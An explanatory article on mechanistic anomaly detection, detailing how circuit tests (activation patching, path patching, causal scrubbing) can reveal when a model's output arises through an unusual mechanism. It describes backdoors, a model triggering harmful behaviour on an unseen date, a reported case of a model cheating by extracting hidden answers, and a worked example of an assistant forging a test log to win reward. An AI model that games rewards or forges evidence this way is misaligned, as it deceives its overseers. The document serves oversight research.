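# Testing whether a circuit found on training inputs explains a model's output on a new input

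## What is a circuit check on a new input meant to detect?

A circuit check on a new input is a proposed test of why a neural network produced a particular output. Researchers identify the parts of the network that produce some desirable behaviour on inputs they trust, then test whether those parts are enough to produce the same behaviour on an input they have not vetted. If they are not, something else in the network contributed, and the output deserves a closer look even if it appears good. The check belongs to a wider research problem called mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a network produces through different mechanisms from those it uses on trusted inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mostly theoretical work on AI safety, introduced the problem in 2022.

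### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the standard example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of extracting information that a network computes internally but does not output.) A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The system may predict footage of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. The predicted images may be identical in all these cases, so examining them more closely does not help to tell the cases apart.

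Christiano wants to explain a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels line up, cameras at different angles agree, and the object keeps its shape and position from frame to frame. Something in the system's computation must account for this. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation, which shows how this particular computation, on these inputs, yields this pattern. The fact that training favoured accurate predictions and that real diamonds stay put explains where the system came from, but not how it works. For a system that simulates physics in detail, the mechanistic explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, and that successive frames match because the arrangement does not change.

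Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The frames still match, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation about a stable arrangement of atoms no longer holds. It also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras so that they stop capturing light from the diamond. It fails even if the replica is correct to the last atom, because atoms normally stay in place by withstanding small disturbances, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason, and suggests that an action that did so might, by definition, not count as stealing it. Much of the proposal depends on this conjecture, and the support for it so far comes from examples like these.

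The same ambiguity affects real systems. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

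### Networks, activations and circuits

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, a list of numbers, passes through many components, each of which computes something from the outputs of earlier ones. In today's language models, the main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and layers of artificial neurons, which process each position separately. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from one input to the next. Researchers often draw the calculation as a computational graph, with a node for each computation and an arrow wherever one computation feeds another.

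Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures error, or to increase a reward, which measures success. A loss might be the distance between a predicted image and the real one, and a reward might be a point for every program that passes its tests. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training input normally get the same loss or reward, however different their internal computations are.

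Anyone with access to a network can read its weights and activations, but a list of several billion numbers explains very little. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe these details as known but opaque, and define mechanistic interpretability as the field that tries to replace them with intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications. A circuit is one form of such an explanation. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, and the rest of the network is its complement. It is an empirical hypothesis that language models have such circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* states it as the claim that small subnetworks carry out most of a model's capabilities, and develops statistical tests for it.

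A circuit hypothesis can also include claims about what the parts compute, such as that one component's activation represents whether the diamond has moved. Interpretability researchers want these labels to help them understand the network. An anomaly detector can in principle work without them, because a list of the relevant parts already specifies which parts of the network should matter and which should not.

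### The formal statement

ARC states the general problem with three ingredients. One is a function f that assigns a real number to every input. It combines the network with some property of its output, so that f(x) might measure how clearly the system predicts a safe-looking diamond on input x, or how much reward an answer earns. Then there is a set D of trusted inputs, on which f varies around an average E[f]. Finally there is a new input, x∗. The question is how much of the difference

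f(x∗) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain why f varies on D, and how much comes from anything else.

Suppose f scores plans for guarding the vault from 0 to 10, according to how safe the diamond looks in the predicted footage, and the average score on D is 6. A new plan scores 9, so there are 3 points above the average to explain. On the trusted inputs, scores vary because some plans lock the vault better than others. If better locks account for 2.8 of the 3 points, the new plan scores well for much the same reason that good plans usually do. If they account for only half a point, the other 2.5 points come from something else, possibly a picture of a diamond held in front of the camera.

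The formula fits less well when the diamond looks equally safe on every trusted input and on the new one. The difference is then zero, so there is nothing to divide up, although the reason the diamond looks safe may have changed completely. For such patterns, ARC also considers the effect itself. If the pattern can come about in N separate ways, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted inputs, one can ask how far each way is responsible for the pattern on x∗. ARC grants that the mechanisms in a real network will not separate so neatly.

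ARC assumes that developers can prepare D carefully enough that the total probability of all the bad reasons is below some small constant ε, so D does not have to be perfectly clean. Developers still need to know that D is good, but they have no comparable knowledge about the inputs on which the detector will run. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, points out that labelled examples of anomalies would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to copy the labels. Jenner also notes that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. One's theory of explanation therefore has to define the central term in the statement above, the mechanisms that explain variation on D.

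### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Engineers have long used a simpler kind of anomaly detection. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave the example of a manufacturer that cannot define a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good. The manufacturer measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection also needs no definition of bad behaviour, but it compares how the network arrives at its outputs.

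The difference matters because a network can handle an ordinary input abnormally and an unusual input normally. For example, a network that learned to add in training might receive larger numbers than it has ever processed. A detector that looks only at inputs would flag them, but Xu would not want an alarm if the network adds them with the algorithm it learned in training.

In Xu's example of the opposite case, a system checks before each decision whether day 50 has arrived, and does something terrible if it has. Training covers only the first 40 days. The input on day 50 may look almost exactly like the input on day 49, but the check gives a different result for the first time. A full explanation of the system's good behaviour in training must include that the check always gave the same result, which is no longer true on day 50. Statistics on what varied during training would miss this,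 because the result never varied. A rule that flags inputs where part of the explanation fails might also flag the first date in a new year, which is harmless, so an unusual mechanism is not necessarily an unintended one.

Researchers can create such cases on purpose with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network, so that the network behaves well on clean inputs and misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. ARC recommends backdoors as a test bed because they put two distinct mechanisms into one network, and an experimenter can easily tell whether a detector has separated them. The detector is given the triggering input and only has to flag it as an attack, which ARC expects to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a network without being given the trigger.

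Other cases do not involve an attacker. When a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and represent the character as ignorant of it. The text can look ordinary in either case.

### The check in outline

The circuit check tries to answer the question by intervening in the network. It has four steps:

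1. Find a circuit that explains the high reward, or low loss, on the trusted inputs.
2. Fix the hypothesis in writing before looking at the new input, so that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit the case it is supposed to judge.
3. Run the network on the new input, but replace every activation that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with the activation that the same component produced on another input.
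4. Compare the resulting output with the original one. If the behaviour survives, the circuit was enough to produce it. If it collapses, something that the hypothesis left out was doing part of the work.

Suppose that in the vault example, the circuit found on trusted inputs consists of components that track the diamond and components that turn its position into a predicted image. Other components track objects close to the cameras, but these never made a difference on the trusted inputs. The new input is a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the lens. The full network predicts an image in which the diamond looks safe. We then replace the activations of the components that track objects near the cameras with activations from inputs that involve no photograph. The network no longer has the information that produced the safe-looking image, and if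 the circuit is right, it now predicts an empty stand. On a plan without tampering, the same replacement should change the prediction very little.

The third step comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a systematic procedure for making every replacement that a hypothesis permits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, designed the procedure to measure how well a hypothesis explains a network's average behaviour over a dataset. The circuit check applies it to the output on one input. This is a stricter test, because a hypothesis that explains the average behaviour well can still explain a particular output poorly.

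### What counts as an explanation

When Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". It was working on heuristic arguments, and it named causal scrubbing as another plausible formalisation that could serve the same purpose in the plan. ARC expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) develops the idea of a heuristic argument, which is deductive reasoning that gives a best estimate of a quantity without proving that the estimate is correct. Later arguments can overturn it. When a heuristic argument contains no information about how two quantities X and Y are related, it provisionally treats them as independent and estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

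Their opening example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This suggests that there are infinitely many, which nobody has proved. The same reasoning for x and x + 1 gives the same estimate, but there it is badly wrong because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Anyone who notices this has to revise the estimate. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out a further correction that changes it drastically.

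Christiano and colleagues hope to automate such reasoning with a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a claim and any set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by comparison, returns no verdict until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a reasonable estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of none that had all six. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC reports that its technical agenda has developed considerably over about the previous 15 months.

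A heuristic argument about a neural network would pick out the relationships between activations that matter for a behaviour, treat the activations as otherwise independent, and calculate what the network should do on average. Causal scrubbing does something similar by experiment. It replaces an activation with one from a randomly drawn input, which has no connection with the input under study. This breaks any relationship the hypothesis left out, and the experimenter can see whether the behaviour depended on it. Redwood Research acknowledges ARC's strong influence and regards its own explanations as equally open to revision, since a later, more specific hypothesis may overturn one that passed the test. The circuit check builds on causal scrubbing, which, unlike a general heuristic estimator, was already in use on small networks in 2022.

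## How do activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing test a circuit?

All three procedures run a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with activations from a different input. Activation patching replaces the whole output of a component. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to another. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every replacement that a circuit hypothesis permits. The procedures test different claims and become stricter in that order.

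### Activation patching

A standard test case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model favours the right name.

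Researchers pair this clean input with an altered one, which resembles it but lacks the information under study. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out the right answer. Activation patching then takes three steps:

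1. Run the network on the altered input and store the activation of the component under study.
2. Run the network on the clean input, but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one. Everything that comes later in the calculation uses the new value.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary clean run.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of a set of components S on input x as

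s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; S ← h))

Here f is the network, M turns its output into a single number such as the logit difference, and S ← h means replacing the activations of the components in S with h. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 1 after the replacement, the effect is 3.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the network on the altered input, restoring one component's activation from the clean run, and measuring how much of the right answer returns. The two directions can give different results. Suppose that two attention heads both supply the name "Mary" and that either is enough. Replacing one head's activation in the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the name, so each head looks irrelevant when tested alone. Restoring one of them in the altered run brings the answer back. If the network instead needs both heads,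 replacing either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one has no effect. Replacement therefore tests whether the network depends on a component when the rest of the network works normally, while restoration tests whether the component's information is enough when the rest of the network lacks it.

With a whole circuit, researchers can also choose whether to patch the circuit or its complement, which gives four designs. Miller and colleagues set out what a good circuit should do in each:

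| Network runs on | Activations patched in | Where | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Altered | Circuit | The right answer disappears |
| Altered input | Clean | Circuit | The right answer returns |
| Clean input | Altered | Complement | The right answer survives |
| Altered input | Clean | Complement | The right answer stays absent |

To test a circuit on a new input, researchers run the network on that input, which serves as the clean input, and give the complement other activations. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in an altered run is not an equivalent test, because those activations were stored while the whole network processed the clean input. A circuit component may have received useful information through a connection that the circuit leaves out, and its stored activation would still contain that information. If researchers replace what travels along every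 connection outside the circuit, information from the clean input can reach the output only through the circuit.

Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if replacing the circuit's activations degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives replacing all the activations outside it. The check on a new input tests sufficiency. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the example of the two redundant heads, where each head alone is sufficient and neither is necessary.

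### Path patching

A component usually passes its output to many later ones, and activation patching changes what all of them receive. If the answer changes, the experiment does not reveal which connection was responsible. Path patching changes one route and, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) puts it, leaves the rest of the network untouched. Researchers can thus study the influence of one component on another. For a connection e_ij from component i to component j, Barez and colleagues give the effect as

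s_ij(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; e_ij ← h_ij))

where h_ij is the replacement for what i sends to j. All other components still receive i's original output.

The difference is easiest to see in a very small network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use one with two components, f₀ and f₁:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The component f₀ reads the input, and f₁ reads the input plus the output of f₀. The final output is the sum of the input and both components' outputs. Suppose f₀ doubles the value it receives and f₁ squares the value it receives. On the input 3, f₀ produces 6, f₁ receives 9 and produces 81, and the final output is 3 + 6 + 81 = 90.

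With 1 as the source input, f₀ produces 2. Activation patching puts this 2 everywhere that f₀'s output goes, so f₁ receives 2 + 3 = 5 and produces 25, and the output is 25 + 2 + 3 = 30. Path patching can put the 2 only in f₁'s input. Then f₁ still produces 25, but f₀ contributes its original 6 to the final sum, so the output is 25 + 6 + 3 = 34. Of the 60 points lost in activation patching, 56 are therefore due to the path from f₀ through f₁, and 4 to the direct path from f₀ to the output.

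Isolating a connection is harder in a real language model because information can also travel between two components through other components. To measure how one attention head directly affects a later component, *Interpretability in the Wild* first runs the model on the original input with that head's activation replaced and all other heads frozen at their original activations. It records what the later component computes, then runs the model on the original input again, overwriting only that component with the recorded value. Freezing the other heads blocks any route through them. The feed-forward (MLP) layers are not frozen, so effects that pass through them still count.

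Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method from single connections to any set of complete paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path starts from its own copy of the input. The small network above has four paths and becomes

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With the same number in all four places, this is the original network. Setting x₃ to 1 and the rest to 3 gives 34, the result of path patching above. A hypothesis is now simply a list of the paths that matter. Those paths start from the input under evaluation, x, and all the others start from a source input, x′. If G_H(x, x′) is the output of this mixed run, and δ measures how far apart two outputs are, the average unexplained effect is

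AUE = E[δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′))]

averaged over pairs of inputs. It is zero if the listed paths reproduce the network's output on every pair.

Path patching can test whether a path matters, by replacing that path, or whether a proposed circuit suffices, by replacing every path outside it. Neither experiment tests what the components compute. In the vault example, path patching could show that information about the cameras reaches the output through a certain head, but not whether the head represents "the camera is working" or "the picture is bright".

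### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also tests statements about what the parts compute, provided that researchers first put them in a precise form. A hypothesis in Redwood Research's format has three parts:

- A graph G of the network's calculation. Researchers may rewrite it, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms or grouping several computations into one node, as long as it gives the same result as the original on every input in the dataset.
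- An interpretation graph I, a simpler calculation that people can follow.
- A correspondence c, which pairs each node of I with a different node of G. If I has an arrow from one node to another, G must have an arrow between their partners.

Nodes of G without a partner in I are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

In Redwood Research's example, each input has three numbers and a true-or-false label that the network should predict. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D reads their outputs. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is, while the third number and C are irrelevant.

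The correspondence pairs up the nodes but contains no rule for reading "yes" or "no" off the activation of A. The procedure therefore tests only whether A's activations on any two inputs that give the same answer are interchangeable. This is weaker than testing whether "A represents whether the first number is greater than 3". A component that encoded yes as no and no as yes would also pass.

The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. One swaps activations that are equivalent under the hypothesis. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label true and a first number greater than 3, so A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7). D's activation can be replaced in the same way, since both inputs have at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places. B's activation cannot, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

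The other kind replaces whatever is irrelevant, with no matching condition. A should depend only on the first number, so the second and third numbers it reads can come from any input. B can receive any first and third numbers, and C can run on an entirely different input.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can at once. It starts at the output and works backwards, and at each component it draws a random input from those that the hypothesis allows. On the input (5, 6, 7), one run might go as follows:

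1. D needs an input on which at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, as on (5, 6, 7). The draw is (1, 9, 2).
2. A must now match (1, 9, 2), whose first number is not greater than 3. The draw is (2, 7, 5).
3. B must also match (1, 9, 2), whose second number is greater than 3. The draw is (0, 4, 1).
4. C can use any input. The draw is (0, 2, 8).
5. A keeps the first number from its draw, which is 2, and takes its other numbers from a random input, (6, 3, 9). It runs on (2, 3, 9).
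6. B keeps the second number from its draw, which is 4, and takes the others from (8, 1, 1). It runs on (8, 4, 1).

D then combines A's activation on (2, 3, 9), B's on (8, 4, 1) and C's on (0, 2, 8). The calculation no longer uses the numbers 5, 6 and 7. The answer at A has also changed from yes to no, which the hypothesis allows because D needs only one yes. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still predict "true" about as well as before. The procedure repeats this with new random draws and averages the results.

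The procedure is recursive because each draw sets the condition that draws further back must match. At A, the drawn input must match the one drawn for D, which may differ from the original input in every number.

In the original network, A, B and C all read the same three numbers, so they could not run on (2, 3, 9), (8, 4, 1) and (0, 2, 8) at the same time. Redwood Research therefore treats the network as a tree, in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. In the tree, giving a component an activation from another input is the same as replacing every copy of the input that feeds into it with that other input. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the tree for a deep network would be enormous, but the program does not need to build it because it can follow one path at a time.

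In the run above, the second and third numbers that A reads both come from (6, 3, 9). This is partly a convention, since the hypothesis would also allow a separate draw for each. Redwood Research uses one random input for everything irrelevant to a given component. Otherwise the result would depend on how researchers drew the graph, for example on whether an attention layer appears as one node or as a separate node for each head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues go further and use one source input for all irrelevant paths in a run.

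Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis doesn't say which activations are equivalent. Suppose the hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, but A actually computes whether it is greater than 4. Path patching would not reveal the mistake, because the first number does reach the output through A, and replacing the irrelevant numbers doesn't change the prediction. Causal scrubbing can reveal it. On the input (5, 1, 7), the hypothesis allows A to take its activation from (4, 0, 2), since 5 and 4 are both greater than 3. But A computes yes for 5 and no for 4, so the network's prediction switches from true to false.

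More specific hypotheses usually permit more replacements and are harder to satisfy. If the interpretation graph has a single node for "is either number greater than 3?", researchers can swap only that node's activation. If they add A and B as separate nodes, they can also mix activations from different inputs within the calculation.

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should not affect the output. An interchange intervention also tests what a component computes, but it makes a change that should matter and compares the result with a prediction. On (5, 1, 7), researchers might replace A's activation with its activation on (2, 0, 6). A's answer should change from yes to no, and since B's answer is already no, the output should change from true to false. Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to describe patching methods in one mathematical language. In their account, path patching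 is a recursive interchange intervention, in which some activations come from runs that already contain replacements.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers can remove a component's contribution without taking its new activation from another input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Some researchers add random noise to the input and use the resulting activations. Redwood Research prefers resampling ablation, which uses the component's activation on a randomly drawn input, because it matches what researchers usually mean when they call a component irrelevant.

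It is more reasonable to claim that a component carries no information that matters for a behaviour than to claim that the network never uses the component's output. The network may still rely on the component's activations staying within their usual range. Replacing the output with enormous numbers would break almost any network, including many whose behaviour does not depend on the details of that output. Replacing it with a randomly drawn activation removes the information but stays within the usual range.

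Redwood Research sees problems with replacing a component's activation with zero or with its average (mean ablation). Either replacement can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If the component's activations all lie on a circle, for example, their average is the centre, where there may be no real activation. The replacement can also change measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a component carries no relevant information, but its average activation happens to make the network's numerical answers larger. Mean ablation will then look harmful on data where the answers were already too high, and helpful where they were too low.

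The third problem is that zero and mean ablation remove all variation. Suppose a network has a backup component that takes over whenever the main component outputs zero. Setting the main component to zero then barely affects performance, and researchers could conclude that it was irrelevant. If they instead replace its activation with one from a random input, the backup stays inactive, the network uses the wrong information, and performance falls.

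Miller and colleagues are less critical of mean ablation, which they group with resampling as more principled than zeros or noise because both keep the network closer to its usual activations. Both also remove only the information that varies across the inputs. When all the source sentences have the same form as the one about Gary, Nora and Naomi, a component that tracks grammar receives much the same activation as before, while one that tracks names receives a different one. The experiment therefore isolates the choice of name from the general ability to write a sentence. A component that does the same thing on every source sentence will seem irrelevant to the task, even if the model could not write without it. This makes the choice of source inputs part of the claim being tested.

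### Faithfulness and loss recovered

After the replacements, researchers need a scale on which to judge how much of the behaviour is left. One common scale runs from the network with every component ablated, at 0, to the intact network, at 1. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, use it for models that process both images and text. They pair each prompt with a random second prompt that has a different answer, and take the replacement activations from the second prompt. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of the right answer minus that of the second prompt's answer. Faithfulness is then the average over all prompts of

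(LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

LD_full comes from the intact model, LD_circuit from the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and LD_none from the model with every component replaced. Suppose that on some prompt LD_full is 4, LD_circuit is 3 and LD_none is −1. LD_none is negative because the replacement activations push the model towards the other prompt's answer. Faithfulness on this prompt is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8.

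*Interpretability in the Wild* used a simpler score, which Miller and colleagues call logit difference recovered. It divides LD_circuit by LD_full without subtracting a baseline, and would give 0.75 for the same run. Scores that subtract a baseline usually fall between 0 and 1, but Barez and colleagues warn that they can be negative or greater than 1, and can become very large when the two ends of the scale are close together.

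For causal scrubbing, Redwood Research measures the percentage of loss recovered:

100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the network's average loss over the dataset, and L_scrubbed is its average loss after the replacements. L_shuffled is the average loss when researchers keep the network's outputs but randomly reassign the correct answers among the inputs. If the three losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the hypothesis recovers (2.2 − 0.6) / (2.2 − 0.2), or 80%.

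Shuffling gives a higher loss than cautious guessing would, because the network's confident predictions are then often wrong. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues choose this baseline in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, because they want to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and the expected loss under that hypothesis is exactly L_shuffled. The percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and they consider it useful for comparing losses but not very meaningful as a fraction.

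Nikankin and colleagues' faithfulness score compares outputs on each prompt, then averages the results. Loss recovered compares average losses over the whole dataset, so a higher loss on one input can cancel a lower loss on another.

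## How is a circuit scored on a single input?

The score for one input is its unexplained output, which is the network's ordinary output on that input minus its average output when everything outside the circuit receives activations from other inputs. If the score is near zero, the circuit reproduces the output even though the rest of the network has no information about the input. The score has no natural scale, so researchers also need to know which scores are normal on trusted inputs.

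Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use nearly the same score, measured in loss, to find which paths are responsible for a particular output. They fix one input, draw many source inputs, and average the change in loss. They also suggest that a large unexplained effect on some inputs could mean that the network uses a distinct mechanism on those inputs, which is what the circuit check is meant to detect.

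### The procedure

Let f(x∗) be the output on the new input, expressed as a single number such as a reward. Let f_C(x∗, z) be the output when the circuit processes x∗ and the complement's activations come from a source input z. With K source inputs, the score is

u(x∗) = f(x∗) − (1/K) × [f_C(x∗, z₁) + … + f_C(x∗, z_K)]

Researchers calculate and interpret it in five steps:

1. Run the intact network on x∗ and record the output.
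2. Draw K source inputs, usually from the trusted inputs. Run the network on each and store its activations.
3. Run the network on x∗ another K times. In each run, use a different source input to replace what travels along every connection outside the circuit.
4. Average the K scrubbed outputs and subtract the average from the original output.
5. Calculate the same score on trusted inputs that played no part in finding the circuit, and see how unusual the new score is among them.

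The third step is fairly easy in a transformer, the design behind most language models, because each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) replaces a connection by subtracting the earlier component's contribution from what the later component reads, then adding the contribution it makes on the source input. If the hypothesis also claims what the circuit's parts compute, causal scrubbing replaces activations inside the circuit too, using matching inputs. The last two steps stay the same.

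A single source input can give a misleading score. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on every combination of 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 source inputs. One circuit predicts which parameter comes next in the description of a Python function. Of the ten combinations where this circuit differed most from the full model, seven used the same source input, a function definition with a parameter called "file". The scrubbed network then tended to predict "file", although the clean input contained no such parameter. Averaging over many source inputs limits the influence of any one of them, and researchers can check whether a few of the K individual outputs dominate the average.

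### A worked example

Suppose a network rewards a coding assistant's answers according to the formula

output = 3s + r

One component computes s, which is 1 if the assistant completed the task and 0 if it did not. Everything else contributes r, a small adjustment for style. The assistant completed the task on half of the trusted inputs. On those inputs, r is −0.5, 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, whatever the value of s. The hypothesis is that the circuit is the component that computes s and r is irrelevant.

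Two new answers each receive a reward of 3. The first is a normal answer that completes the task, with s = 1 and r = 0. The second is an exploit that does not complete the task, with s = 0 and r = 3. It contains a string of text to which the network happens to give a very high style adjustment.

To score the normal answer, researchers keep s at 1 and draw r from trusted inputs. The average of r is 0, so the average scrubbed output is 3 and the unexplained output is 3 − 3 = 0. For the exploit, s stays at 0, so the average scrubbed output is 0 and the unexplained output is 3 − 0 = 3. On any trusted input, the unexplained output equals r, which stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

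These figures are based on the exact average of r, but researchers have to estimate it from a finite number of source inputs. The standard deviation of r is √((0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3), or about 0.41, so with K = 25 the standard error of the average is 0.41/√25, or about 0.08. That is too small to hide the exploit. Halving the standard error would take four times as many source inputs.

Researchers can also reverse the test by holding the complement at its values on the new input and resampling the circuit. The average of 3s over the trusted inputs is 1.5, so the normal answer now gets 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 on average, and the exploit gets 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. On trusted inputs the result lies between 1 and 2.

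| Answer | s | r | Output | Circuit held, complement resampled | Unexplained output | Complement held, circuit resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Exploit | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Together, the two tests divide each answer's difference from the trusted average between the circuit and its complement, as ARC's formal statement requires. Both answers score 1.5 points above the trusted average of 1.5. In the normal answer, the circuit accounts for all 1.5 points. In the exploit, the complement adds 3 points and the circuit subtracts 1.5.

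The parts add up exactly because the output is a sum. Suppose instead that the output is 3 whenever s = 1 or r = 1, and that r is always 0 on trusted inputs. A new input with s = 1 and r = 1 has no unexplained output, because s alone is enough to produce the 3. In the reverse test, however, the output stays at 3 for every draw of s, while on trusted inputs it averages 1.5. This shows that a second mechanism is also enough to produce the high reward.

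Neither test detects an exploit that sets s to 1. Suppose the component that computes s is supposed to read an official test log, but also responds to text in the answer that looks like a log. An assistant that fails the task can then forge a log in its answer. This gives s = 1 and r = 0, so the forgery gets the same results as the normal answer in both tests.

The hypothesis must also explain what determines s. Researchers could add the claim that s depends only on the official log. They could then replace the answer text that reaches the component that sets s with text from trusted inputs. This removes the forged log, so s falls to 0 and the unexplained output rises to 3. On honest answers, the same replacement leaves s unchanged. An assistant that altered the official log would still pass, because the extended hypothesis takes that log as given.

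### Calibrating the score on trusted inputs

The comparison with trusted inputs can take the form of a conformal p-value, which is based on the rank of the new score. If researchers have scored n held-out trusted inputs, then

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

None of the 99 trusted inputs scores as high as the exploit, so the exploit's p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. An ordinary answer with r = 0.5 ties with about 33 trusted inputs and gets a p-value of about 0.34. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones, its p-value has at most a 1% chance of being 0.01 or less. This limits false alarms on ordinary inputs, but not the number of missed exploits.

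Researchers can instead fix a threshold in advance, such as the 99th percentile of trusted scores. The percentile of a sample may be lower than the true one, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take a score that ranks slightly higher. Suppose researchers have n independent scores in ascending order and use the one at rank m as an upper bound for the true p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction. The bound holds whenever fewer than m scores fall below the true percentile. For a continuous distribution, the number that do follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that the bound holds is

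Pr(Binomial(n, p) ≤ m − 1)

This does not depend on the shape of the distribution. For the 99th percentile, the sixth-highest of 1,049 scores is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Rarer events require far more data. For the 99.9th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give 31,236 scores for 99.9% confidence, with a small margin in rank. The scores must also be independent. Because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million combinations reuse the same 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 source inputs, they cautiously treat the combinations as only 1,000 independent samples.

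Scores on the trusted inputs and the new input are comparable only if researchers compute them in the same way. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently insignificant changes in the ablation method. The number of source inputs, the distribution they come from and the type of ablation should therefore be the same for every input scored.

Calibration cannot make up for a poor hypothesis. If r ranged from −3 to 3 on trusted inputs, the check would miss the exploit, because its score of 3 would not be unusual. Published circuits can leave out a great deal even on ordinary inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*,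 which picks the right name in sentences about two people, the divergence averaged 5.15 and ranged from 0.03 to 14.64. For a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, the average was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31. An exploit would be easier to spot with the second circuit than with the first.

### Signed or absolute differences

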